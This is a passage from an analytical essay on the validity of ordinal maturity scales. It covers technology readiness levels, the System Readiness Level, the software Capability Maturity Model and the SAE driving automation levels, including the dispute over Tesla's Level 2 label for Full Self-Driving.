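The scale fits some fields badly, whatever the guidance. Space hardly changes, so a component that worked there once will probably work there again. In computing, a technology can reach level 9 and later become unusable, and the scale has no level for this. SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message, was secure when it came out in 1995, but by 2015 cheap computing power had made it unsafe. Héder concludes that a TRL for information technology means little without a date and a named environment. The same must be true of AI systems, because their users and attackers keep changing.

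Héder also predicted that applicants would abuse the levels to win grants. This is plausible, but hardly any of the projects had finished when Héder wrote, so the prediction rests on policy documents rather than on what applicants did.

### What practitioners find difficult

The main study of how organisations use the scale is *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020). The researchers interviewed 19 people at seven organisations (NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google), identified 15 difficulties and asked practitioners to rank them. The team's 2015 paper had already described the interviews.

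*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) gives the detailed rankings. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five difficulties and picked the most and the least critical in each set. Every difficulty appeared five times, so its score could range from −5 (always picked as least critical) to 5 (always picked as most critical). The table shows each difficulty's mean score across the 113 people who completed the exercise.

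| Difficulty | Type | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating components into a system | System | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between components | System | 1.47 |
| Changes to a proven system or its environment | System | 1.30 |
| Readiness of the system as a whole | System | 0.88 |
| Likelihood of reaching the next level | Planning | 0.35 |
| Imprecise levels | Validity | 0.35 |
| Effort needed to reach the next level | Planning | 0.26 |
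| Choosing which components to assess | System | 0.24 |
| Subjective ratings | Validity | 0.15 |
| Matching levels to stages of development | Planning | −0.23 |
| Waivers for technologies below the required level | Planning | −0.81 |
| Deciding how to act on the ratings | System | −0.82 |
| Back-up plans | Planning | −0.84 |
| Fitting levels into technology roadmaps | Planning | −1.47 |
| Displaying the ratings | System | −2.67 |

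The top four all concern the move from single components to a whole system. TRLs rate each component separately, but components that work well alone can fail when combined. An Alstom engineer told the interviewers that a technology isn't ready unless it integrates with what surrounds it.

The order in the middle of the table means little, because the differences are small and respondents varied widely. Subjective ratings scored close to zero because respondents disagreed about them, picking them as most critical 123 times and as least critical 106 times. The sample was also narrow. Invitations to about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society and online posts brought 190 responses, and 61% of the usable ones came from aerospace or defence. But the same four difficulties ranked highest however the researchers divided the sample.

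Many organisations rate a whole system at the level of its least mature component. This "weakest link" rule is legitimate on an ordinal scale because it uses only the order of the levels, but it can mislead about how much work remains. A BP manager described a blowout preventer, a safety device for oil wells, whose rating dropped to TRL 3 because of some new valves. Management was alarmed, although a quick test in a pressure chamber would have brought the valves to TRL 5.

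### The System Readiness Level

*A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez et al., 2009) proposes a single number for a whole system, the System Readiness Level (SRL). One of its examples is the Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA lost it partly because one component used metric units and another used imperial ones, although each component was mature on its own. The researchers therefore give every link between two technologies an integration readiness level (IRL), from 1 (the developers have identified an interface) to 9 (the link has worked on a mission).

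The SRL combines the two sets of ratings in four steps.

1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. A technology's link with itself counts as 1, and a missing link counts as 0.
2. For each technology, multiply the IRL of each of its links by the TRL of the technology at the other end, and add up the products.
3. Divide this sum by the number of links, including the technology's link with itself.
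4. Average the results for all the technologies.

Technology *i* scores SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ, where nᵢ is its number of links, and the system's SRL is the mean of these scores. Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the SRL to phases of a defence programme. For example, they place a system with an SRL of 0.40 to 0.59 in technology development, and one with an SRL of 0.60 to 0.79 in system development and demonstration.

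Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, tests the formula on three technologies at TRL 9, 6 and 6. The link between the first and second is at IRL 1, the link between the second and third is at IRL 7, and the first and third have no link. The technologies then score:

- first: (1 + 0.11 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.54
- second: (0.11 × 1 + 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.43
- third: (0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.59

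The SRL is the mean of these scores, 0.52. If the engineers add a fully mature link between the first and third technologies, the third one's score rises to 0.73 and the SRL to 0.58. But the third technology's own TRL, divided by 9, is only 0.67, so its link to a mature technology has made it look readier than it is.

The average also hides the system's worst problem, the link at IRL 1. Kujawski would instead report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, here 6 and 1, or count the technologies and links at each level. Neither method requires arithmetic on the levels, and both show the weak link immediately.

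Sauser and colleagues compare the SRL to a student's grade average, which also turns ordinal grades into numbers. They accept that comparing the SRLs of two different systems would be questionable, as would comparing a physics student's average with a biology student's. Kujawski replies that a grade average doesn't multiply grades together, and that a project shouldn't proceed on the strength of a high average if a critical technology is far behind.

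*Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) calls the SRL calculation "meaningless" because TRLs and IRLs are ordinal. That goes a little too far, since by Hand's argument the formula might still forecast delays. Sauser answered Kujawski's objections by saying that the SRL was working well for customers. But a record of forecasts would be much better evidence than satisfied customers, and the 2009 paper acknowledges that the SRL still needed validation on real cases. John Deere tried the SRL on one project and gave it up because the team could not make the mathematics work.

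### Estimating the gaps between levels

One obvious way to deal with the unknown distances between levels is to estimate them. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, had experts judge how much more mature one level was than another, then used the analytic hierarchy process to turn these pairwise judgements into numerical weights. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) gives the resulting values for levels 4 to 8.

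| TRL | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrow's value | 1.14 | 1.97 | 2.74 | 4.26 | 6.81 |

On these values, the step from 7 to 8 is more than three times the step from 5 to 6. An ordinal scale allows this relabelling because the order of the levels stays the same, but the relabelling can reverse a comparison of SRLs.

Suppose an engineer is comparing two designs for the same system, a kind of comparison that Sauser and colleagues do recommend. Each design has two technologies linked at IRL 7. Design A's technologies are at TRL 4 and 8, and design B's are at TRL 6 and 7. After each level is divided by 9, the SRL for two linked technologies simplifies to (TRL₁ + TRL₂)(1 + IRL)/4.

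| | Design A (TRL 4 and 8) | Design B (TRL 6 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| SRL with the usual numbers | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| SRL with Conrow's values | 0.39 | 0.35 |

With the usual numbers, B looks readier than A and even qualifies for a later phase of the programme. Conrow's values reverse the ranking, although neither design has changed.

Conrow's values may not be accurate for the system in question, so they do not settle the matter. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, object that it is unclear what the experts meant by maturity. They repeated the exercise with recorded development times, from level 1 to level 6, for seven NASA aeronautics technologies. The step from level 5 to level 6 took six years for a fibre seal, its longest step, and 0.2 years for a thermal barrier, its shortest.

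Their method also has limits. They had no data on how long each technology took to reach level 1, so they assumed one year for all of them. They also compared levels by ratios of time, so their coefficients are essentially the recorded times on a new scale. Still, the raw times are enough to show that no single set of distances between levels fits all seven technologies. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, likewise report that the scale has no consistent unit and that the relative size of its steps can vary between technologies.

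Better distances between levels would not make the average reliable, because a project usually has to wait for its slowest technology, and an average lets the fast ones compensate. Bakke and Haskins discuss a model of spacecraft schedules that compared six technologies all at TRL 6 with a mixed set at TRL 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8. Both sets average 6, but the mixed set had the greater risk of delay. Conrow's values make the mixed set look readier, with an average of 3.4 against 2.7.

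### Predicting overruns, and the case for a gate

Much better evidence supports a simpler use of TRLs, as a gate that keeps immature technology out of a programme. The table lists results reported in later papers.

| Sample | Comparison | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 US defence programmes | TRL 7 or higher at the start of system development, against lower levels | Almost on time and on budget, against 32% growth in development cost and a 20-month delay | Olechowski and colleagues |
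| Past US defence projects | Least mature technology within a recommended limit of 3 levels below TRL 8, against projects that broke the limit | 7.7 months late and 3.2% over budget, against 31.2 months and 35.5% | Bakke and Haskins |
| US government programmes | All technologies mature, against some immature | 4.8% over budget, against 34.9% | Bakke and Haskins |
| 37 US weapon systems | Effect of guidance on technology maturity | A statistically significant effect on schedule overruns | Olechowski and colleagues |
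| 28 NASA programmes | Average TRL, weighted by each component's cost | Explained 26% of the variation in schedule slip | Fahimian and Behdinan |

The first three rows show large differences between programmes above and below a threshold. These differences support having a threshold somewhere near TRL 7 but provide little evidence about the other levels. Averaging TRLs gives the weakest result in the table, although a correlation of about 0.5 is not negligible.

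It is less clear how much of the difference is due to the gate itself. Managers who wait for mature technology may be more careful in other ways, and programmes that rely on immature technology may be more ambitious to begin with. Bakke and Haskins cite one study in which creeping requirements did more damage than immature technology, and another in which the maturity of the design at a later review predicted overruns better than the TRL did. Olechowski and colleagues mention a study that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. The samples come from a few US agencies and probably overlap.

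A technology can also stay on budget and still fail in use. Fahimian and Behdinan describe a satellite solar array at TRL 6 that had shown no cost growth or delay. After launches between 1999 and 2001, the arrays lost power in orbit, and insurance claims for six spacecraft came to $1.04 billion.

A gate at TRL 7 also needs assessors who can tell level 6 from level 7, and the little evidence on this is discouraging. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 exercise in which technology developers and managers rated the same data three levels apart. The two groups disagreed partly about what counts as a relevant environment. Developers thought tests in real conditions were too expensive, while managers thought simulations were an inadequate substitute.

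In their own survey, Bakke and Haskins asked a few dozen engineers and managers to match 18 typical descriptions to levels without looking up the scale. Levels 1 and 9 had the most correct answers, at 57%. The confusion was worst around levels 5 to 7, which matters because the Department of Defense expects TRL 6 at one milestone and TRL 7 at the next. Most respondents knew little about TRLs, so trained assessors would presumably do better. Neither exercise yields a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa.

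Assessors may also have a stake in the rating. The person who knows a technology best is often the one developing it, and a John Deere manager told the interviewers that whoever favours a technology will rate it higher than everyone else. Independent assessors and specific test criteria, which Héder found missing in the EU, should reduce both problems.

The other main argument for TRLs is that they give researchers, managers and customers a shared vocabulary. NASA wanted one because its researchers and mission planners had different ideas of what counted as proof. A manager who hears that a component is at TRL 4 knows that it has worked only in a laboratory, which is useful even if nobody can say how far level 4 is from level 5. At John Deere, tying levels to stages of development helped people see that they should not be inventing new technology in the middle of a product programme.

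In Tomaschek and colleagues' survey, 75 of the 167 respondents said that customers required the scale, which makes its wide adoption weaker evidence of usefulness. The vocabulary is also not fully shared. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale, and the subsea oil industry has one with eight levels, numbered 0 to 7. Bakke and Haskins suggest naming the version with the number to avoid confusing one industry's TRL 7 with another's.

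### Adding more scales

Engineers have responded to the gaps in TRLs by inventing more readiness levels. Besides the scale for integration, there are scales for manufacturing, software, logistics, human factors, social acceptance and legality. Australia's renewable energy agency has a six-level Commercial Readiness Index because a technology at TRL 9 may still have no buyers.

Extra scales help if people keep the scores separate. Sauser and colleagues give illustrative ratings for a naval example with 20 technologies. Technology 11 is at TRL 9, but both its links to other technologies are at integration readiness level (IRL) 5. An engineer who sees both ratings knows that the finished component still needs integration work.

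With several readiness scales instead of one, many systems can no longer be ranked against each other. One system is clearly readier than another only if it is at least as high on every scale. If the scales were unrelated, this would hold for about half of all pairs with two scales and one pair in eight with four, ignoring ties. Real readiness scales tend to rise together, so the true shares would be higher. When neither system is ahead on every scale, the choice depends on what the buyer needs, and it is better for the buyer to see that.

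Combining the scales into one number repeats the original problem, now with more ordinal ratings being summed. *A Quantitative Analysis of System Readiness Level Plus (SRL+)* nevertheless proposes adding more scales to the SRL, such as manufacturing readiness.

Multiplying the TRL and IRL ratings may also count some evidence twice, because a link can by definition reach IRL 9 only if the technologies it connects have reached TRL 9. Jimenez and Mavris, two critics of the SRL, would instead include integration in the description of each TRL. This avoids the multiplication, but assessors would then have to judge two properties with one number, and a component that works perfectly alone but connects badly would have no obvious level.

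## The Capability Maturity Model for software

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates organisations that write software, whereas technology readiness levels rate technologies. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, developed the model. The institute began work on it in 1986, after a request for a way to assess the government's software contractors. At the time, software projects often finished late and at double the planned cost. The model was based on the idea that how an organisation works helps predict how its next project will turn out.

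The model is meant to measure process maturity, which is how thoroughly an organisation defines, manages, measures and controls its software development process, and how effective that process is. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) divides process maturity into five levels and describes them as an ordinal scale.

| Level | How the organisation works | Process areas | Goals |
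|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on individuals | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers plan each project and track its cost and schedule | 6 | 20 |
| 3. Defined | Every project uses a version of one documented process | 7 | 17 |
| 4. Managed | Managers set numerical quality goals and measure progress towards them | 2 | 6 |
| 5. Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to prevent defects and improve the process | 3 | 9 |

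A process area is a group of related practices, such as project planning or peer review, with two to four goals.

### From interviews to a single level

A trained team first gave the organisation's staff a questionnaire and used the answers to decide what to investigate. The team then visited the site, interviewed staff, read documents and judged whether the organisation met each goal. It reported strengths and weaknesses, and a profile of the process areas the organisation had satisfied. Companies used these "assessments" to improve their own work, and government buyers used similar "evaluations" to compare bidders.

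The rule for turning a profile into a level is conjunctive. An organisation must meet every goal to satisfy a process area, and it must satisfy every area at a level, and at all the levels below, to reach that level. Consider three organisations:

| Organisation | Level 2 areas satisfied | Higher areas satisfied | Goals met | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 51 of 52 | Level 1 |
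| B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 52 | Level 1 |
| C | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 20 of 52 | Level 2 |

A fails only one goal, which is to keep affected staff informed about which software versions are current. That goal belongs to level 2, so A gets the same rating as B, which follows none of the model's practices, and a lower rating than C. Few real organisations look like A, but a buyer who sees only the levels can't tell A from B.

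Conjunctive rules are sensitive to error, and severely so for level 3, which requires an organisation to meet 37 goals. If assessors have a 98% chance of recognising each goal that an organisation has met, and their errors are independent, an organisation that meets all 37 has only a 47% chance of getting its level 3 rating (0.98³⁷). Errors on related goals probably occur together, which would raise that figure.

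### Why the levels come in this order

Paulk and colleagues gave practical reasons for the order of levels 2 to 5. Under deadline pressure, teams abandon good engineering practices unless their managers can already plan and track projects, so level 2 comes before level 3. Measurements from different projects are hard to compare until the projects share a defined process, so level 3 comes before level 4. If results already vary widely, nobody can tell whether a change has improved them, so level 4 comes before level 5.

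In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), James Bach, a process specialist who had worked at the software company Borland, objected that the model had no formal theoretical basis. He wrote that it relied on the experience of "very knowledgeable people", so its underlying theory seemed to be that experts know what they are doing. Bach noted that other experts disagreed, such as Gerald Weinberg, who rejected the whole concept of process maturity and described organisations by their patterns of behaviour.

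The reasons for the order amount to a theory of sorts, which researchers could test, but there was little evidence for it at the highest levels. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged that there were too few level 4 and level 5 organisations to generalise from, and that they had defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries. They also accepted that a level 1 organisation could benefit from peer reviews, a level 3 practice, although they thought the reviews would not reach their full potential.

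The rule requires every level 3 organisation to have met the level 2 goals, so the ratings would look cumulative even if organisations acquired the practices in no particular order. A proper test of the levels would need each organisation's full profile, and evidence on whether organisations like A do as badly as their rating implies.

Some supporters of the model did not use its levels. Judy Bamberger co-wrote the first version, *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (1991). In an article that Bach (1997) introduced, she found the model's practices useful but advised ignoring its levels and ratings.

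### The dispute over the questionnaire

The SEI published its first questionnaire in 1987 as a simple tool for finding weaknesses. It had 85 graded yes/no questions, such as whether the organisation used a formal procedure to estimate the size of its software. A scoring algorithm turned the answers into one of the five levels.

In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined how the SEI's evaluation programme used this method to rank defence contractors. They argued that the grading system was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging an organisation, and they questioned the algorithm's statistical reliability. In an update, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) called the 85 answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts.

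Watts Humphrey, who had brought the maturity framework to the SEI from IBM, and his colleague Bill Curtis replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* (1991). They said the critique had a serious flaw, because the SEI instructed evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on the grade. They also reported a reliability of 0.9 for the level 2 and level 3 questions but gave no details of the study.

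The instruction was sensible, but it is not much of a defence of the grade. It suggests that the SEI also thought the grade was too weak to decide a contract, and the SEI could not control how buyers used the grade.

### How consistent the answers were

The 0.9 figure is a Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how far the answers to different questions rise and fall together. Alpha runs from 0 to 1, and psychometricians often ask for at least 0.9 when important decisions depend on a score. *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire* (Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, 1997) tested the claim with two groups of experienced software maintainers, who described their own departments. Alpha was 0.84 for 40 people who answered 25 of the questions, and 0.92 for 39 people who answered 56. Both results imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 85 questions, which supports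 Humphrey and Curtis's figure.

Alpha rises with the number of questions, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its questions are weakly correlated. For *N* questions with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is *Nr* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), so 85 questions with an average correlation of 0.16 give an alpha of 0.94. A high alpha also leaves doubt about organisations near a cut-off, because even at 0.92 the standard error of a score is about 0.28 of a standard deviation (√(1 − 0.92)).

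Alpha also assumes that the questions measure a single dimension. Fusaro and colleagues made this assumption because nobody had investigated it systematically. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) later did so with 676 full assessments from 2000 to 2002. It found three dimensions, each with an alpha above 0.9. One covered the level 2 process areas, one level 3, and one levels 4 and 5. *The Internal Consistency of the ISO/IEC 15504 Software Process Capability Scale* (El Emam, 1998) examined a related international standard, which rates each process separately instead of the whole organisation. In 332 ratings from 23 organisations, the paper found two dimensions, one for carrying out a process and one for managing it quantitatively.

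These results are evidence against treating maturity as a single quantity, but they don't rule out a single order, because factor analysis of pass/fail data can put easy and hard items in separate factors even when both depend on the same ability. The merging of levels 4 and 5 is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with Paulk and colleagues' admission that they knew little about either level.

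### Whether assessors agreed

The best evidence on rater agreement comes from the SPICE trials of the same international standard. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) pooled four studies covering 70 processes in 19 projects at seven European organisations. Two or three professional assessors attended the same interviews, read the same documents and then independently rated each practice on a four-point scale. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the processes at 0.44 or less and a quarter at 0.78 or more.

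In one of the four studies, *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (El Emam, Briand and Smith, 1996), six of the 15 processes missed the minimum benchmark for agreement, three of them because of an assessor's bias. El Emam's pooled figures slightly overstate agreement because they exclude one process on which an assessor showed extreme bias.

El Emam proposed calling agreement "substantial" if it was above the median for these assessments. A sponsor can use this to compare an assessment with others, but not to judge whether the agreement is good enough to decide a contract.

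Separate teams would probably agree less than these assessors did, because they would ask different questions and see different documents. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a 1992 article that described inconsistent results when different teams assessed the same organisation. Ten years after the first questionnaire, Fusaro and colleagues knew of no published study of rater agreement under the SEI's methods for the CMM.

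### Defects, cost and schedule

Many companies published case studies in which a higher level brought fewer defects or lower costs. Goldenson and colleagues explain that these are weak evidence about the average company, because companies whose efforts fail rarely publicise them and immature organisations seldom keep the records that would show a failure.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 100 companies adopt the model, and costs fall by 10% at 50 of them and rise by 10% at the other 50, so the average effect is zero. If 20 of the successes and one of the failures publish their results, the published average is a saving of about 9%.

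Surveys reduce this problem by including organisations that had no success to report. Goldenson and colleagues describe a survey of 138 respondents from 56 organisations, one to three years after an assessment. At level 3, 80% of respondents rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Respondents at higher levels also reported better product quality, productivity and morale. The link with meeting budgets was not quite statistically significant, and customer satisfaction dipped at level 2. Respondents knew their organisation's level, so their expectations of a mature organisation may explain some of the difference.

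A study of US Air Force contract records, which Goldenson and colleagues also review, avoids that difficulty. It found that projects at higher levels generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule, but it covered only levels 1 to 3. The most striking figures come from the consultant Capers Jones and are the least trustworthy. He reported that moving from the bottom to the top of his firm's own seven-level scale raised productivity by 350% and cut defects by 90%. But where companies had no records, his firm asked project teams to reconstruct their effort from memory and estimated defects from similar companies.

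The benefit may also depend on the size of the organisation. El Emam and Birk assessed how well 56 projects analysed their software requirements and compared the ratings with project performance. Higher capability was associated with higher productivity in organisations with more than 50 IT staff, but the evidence for this link in smaller organisations was weak.

Together, the studies make it likely that level 3 organisations perform better on average than level 1 organisations. They don't show how much of the difference the model caused, since well-run companies may find it easier both to reach level 3 and to deliver on time. They also establish little about levels 4 and 5. *Managerial and Organizational Assumptions in the CMM's*, a later analysis of the thinking behind the model and its successor, found little convincing research connecting such programmes to widespread gains in profit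 or product quality.

### Competing for a level

By the late 1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores when awarding contracts, and the Air Force was encouraging potential contractors to reach level 3. Paulk and colleagues had warned that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later step about two years. Contractors with bids due sooner therefore had a strong reason to look for a shortcut.

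Companies could take a shortcut by choosing what the assessors looked at. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged that a large company could define the "organization" by location, management or type of product, and that the choice of unit or projects could change the result. Suppose a company has ten units, each with an independent 20% chance of passing at level 3. The chance that at least one passes is 89%, and if one does, the company can advertise a level 3 rating that most of its units would not get.

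Contractors also influenced what evaluators saw and heard. By 2000 they were offering unsuitable sample projects, giving deliberately vague or overly detailed answers, and coaching staff before interviews. It is unclear how common this was, but coaching is a particular problem when evaluators rely on interviews, because a rehearsed team can describe a process it rarely follows.

This weakens the reassuring results on reliability. Jung and Goldenson's 676 assessments were all for internal improvement, where staff have good reason to be frank about problems. Their answers may be much less informative when a contract depends on them. Coaching could even raise internal consistency, because staff would have learned to answer yes to every question.

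Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) pointed out that a level was also much easier for companies to claim than for buyers to verify, because SEI-certified auditors, not the institute itself, awarded the levels. A writer in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's complained that companies misused their levels as proof of superior products, much as Canadians had boasted of topping a United Nations index designed for planning development programmes.

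The SEI replaced the CMM in the early 2000s with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), mainly to merge overlapping and sometimes conflicting models for software, systems engineering and other fields. CMMI also addressed some of the problems with levels. Organisations could choose a "continuous" version that rates each process area separately, which would show organisation A's single weakness without hiding its strengths. Later appraisal rules required a disclosure statement naming the unit assessed, and made ratings expire after three years. Organisations could still choose a single maturity level, with the same all-or-nothing rule. In 2009, Bollinger and McGowan were still critical of the old questionnaire. They thought CMMI was the best available set of requirements for important software systems, but described those requirements as necessary and not sufficient.

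## Driving automation levels and autonomy tiers for AI agents

The driving automation levels describe how a person and a car share the work of driving, not how mature the technology is. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published them in 2014. They later became a model for schemes that sort AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or browsing the web.

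### Dividing up the work of driving

The 2021 edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), has six levels.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when the system can't continue | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
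| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A user who must be ready to drive | Limited |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A manufacturer assigns a feature a level by answering five questions. Does the system either steer or control speed? Does it do both at once? Does it also monitor the road and respond to what happens there? Does it also handle the "fallback", which means responding when something fails or the vehicle leaves its operating conditions, for instance by stopping on the shoulder? Are those conditions limited? SAE calls them the operational design domain, and they include road types, speeds, weather and geographical area.

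The levels apply to individual features, not whole cars. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. A feature can also look more automated than it is. If a car parks itself while its driver stands outside holding down a button on the key, the feature is at Level 2, because the driver has to watch for hazards such as a dog running into the car's path. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

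### What the order of the levels means

SAE's levels are ordered by how much responsibility the system has, not by its ability or safety. From Level 0 to Level 4, each step gives the system more of the driving task, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE says the levels imply no ranking by merit or technical sophistication, but it goes a little too far in describing them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which in Stevens's terms would make them like football shirt numbers.

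A higher SAE level does not necessarily mean that a system is harder to build or can do more. SAE classes driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks as Level 4, and these have existed for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. A Level 4 shuttle that serves one street may also do less than a Level 2 car that can steer across a whole city under its driver's supervision.

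These odd comparisons arise because the standard combines two dimensions, the user's role and the operating conditions. SAE acknowledges that the two are independent and says it merged them for simplicity. It therefore recommends describing a feature by both its level and its operating conditions. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's driverless cars at Level 4. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). The restriction made the cars less useful for some journeys but did not change their level.

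The level is also a poor guide to safety, because it specifies what the driver is supposed to do, not how well the driver or the system will perform. SAE says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could verify them. They reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classed as ready to take over.

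Many people nevertheless treat the levels as a ladder. SAE International's early summary, *Automated driving*, described "a step-wise progression through the levels". ANSI, the US standards institute, writes that automation increases "on a gradient" as the levels rise. SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5, which a gradient would allow, because they would make it unclear who is responsible for what.

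Drivers need to understand that division of responsibility too. In *Towards a human-centric taxonomy of automation types*, researchers at MIT's AgeLab tested how well consumers interpreted SAE's terms and some simpler alternatives. Based on the results, they proposed describing the human role as either "driving" or "riding". The study tested comprehension, not whether engineers would assign the same level to the same feature.

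### When a Level 3 driver does not respond

At Level 3, the user can stop watching the road but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people work with automation, examined what should happen if the user doesn't respond. They compared four ways for a car to issue the request, and Inagaki (2018) gives the ranking.

| Request to the driver | If the driver does nothing | Rank |
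|---|---|---|
| Take over within a set time, and the system will switch off once you have | The car continues towards a safe stop | 1 |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off, though a refusal makes the car continue towards a safe stop | 2 |
| Take over within a set time (the standard Level 3 request) | The system switches off and nobody is driving | 3 |
| Take over now, because the system is switching off | Nobody is driving | 4 |

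The ranking comes from expected values. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit if the driver does, *b* the benefit if the car brings itself to safety, and *c* the harm if nobody is driving. The standard request is worth *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*), and the top-ranked request is worth *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*). The top-ranked request is better by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever drivers sometimes fail to respond. If *p* is 0.9, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 20, the standard request is worth −1.1 and the top-ranked one 0.95.

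This assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to both requests. They might respond less often if they knew the car could handle the situation without them. With these numbers, though, the top-ranked request would still be better even if nobody ever responded, because it would be worth 0.5.

Inagaki concluded that the best design fitted neither Level 3 nor Level 4 in the 2016 edition of the standard, because Level 3 left the fallback to the driver and Level 4 required a system that didn't rely on the driver at all. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between these two levels among the main changes in the 2021 edition. A feature that prompts the driver to take over is now at Level 4 if it can always bring the car to safety when the driver doesn't respond, and at Level 3 if it can do so only most of the time.

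This settles most of the classification problem, but Level 3 still covers very different designs. If the driver misses a request to take over, one car might nearly always reach the shoulder by itself, while another might switch off. A buyer who knows only that a feature is Level 3 can't tell which will happen.

### Tesla's Level 2 label

In California, the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 has legal consequences. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate a vehicle with a Level 3 or higher feature on public roads, but not one with a Level 2 feature. In 2020 Tesla began a pilot of City Streets, a feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package that drives in city traffic under the driver's supervision. The DMV asked for details to check that Tesla wasn't testing without the right permit, according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will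 Always Be a Level 2*.

Tesla replied that City Streets would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter from November 2020 listing things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December Tesla told the DMV that the final release would also be Level 2. It did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, according to a letter quoted by The Deep Dive.

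The statement about the final release mattered because SAE classifies test vehicles by their intended production design. A Level 4 feature in development is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. If Tesla had described City Streets as an early version of a driverless feature, the same software with the same attentive drivers would have been classified at a higher level, and Tesla would probably have needed a permit.

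Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was talking publicly about reaching Level 5 by the end of 2021. The California DMV raised this in a call with Tesla in March 2021, when the pilot had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by non-employees. According to notes released by the California DMV (2021), Tesla's CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Tesla also said that moving to higher levels would take roughly one or two million miles per driver intervention. SAE's definitions include no such performance standard. In April the DMV wrote to Tesla to confirm that the company would seek permits if it developed a feature at Level 3 or above.

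Tesla's label correctly described the driver's job. In a 2024 inquiry, the US road safety regulator NHTSA also called the feature a "partial automation system", which matches SAE's name for Level 2. But the label depended partly on Tesla's intentions, which the DMV could not test. Tesla would have been gaming the threshold if it described the product as Level 2 to avoid needing a permit, but the letters don't show whether that was its reason.

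The DMV eventually acted against Tesla's marketing but did not challenge the system's automation level. In December 2025 it found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had 60 days to act or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that drivers must supervise, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

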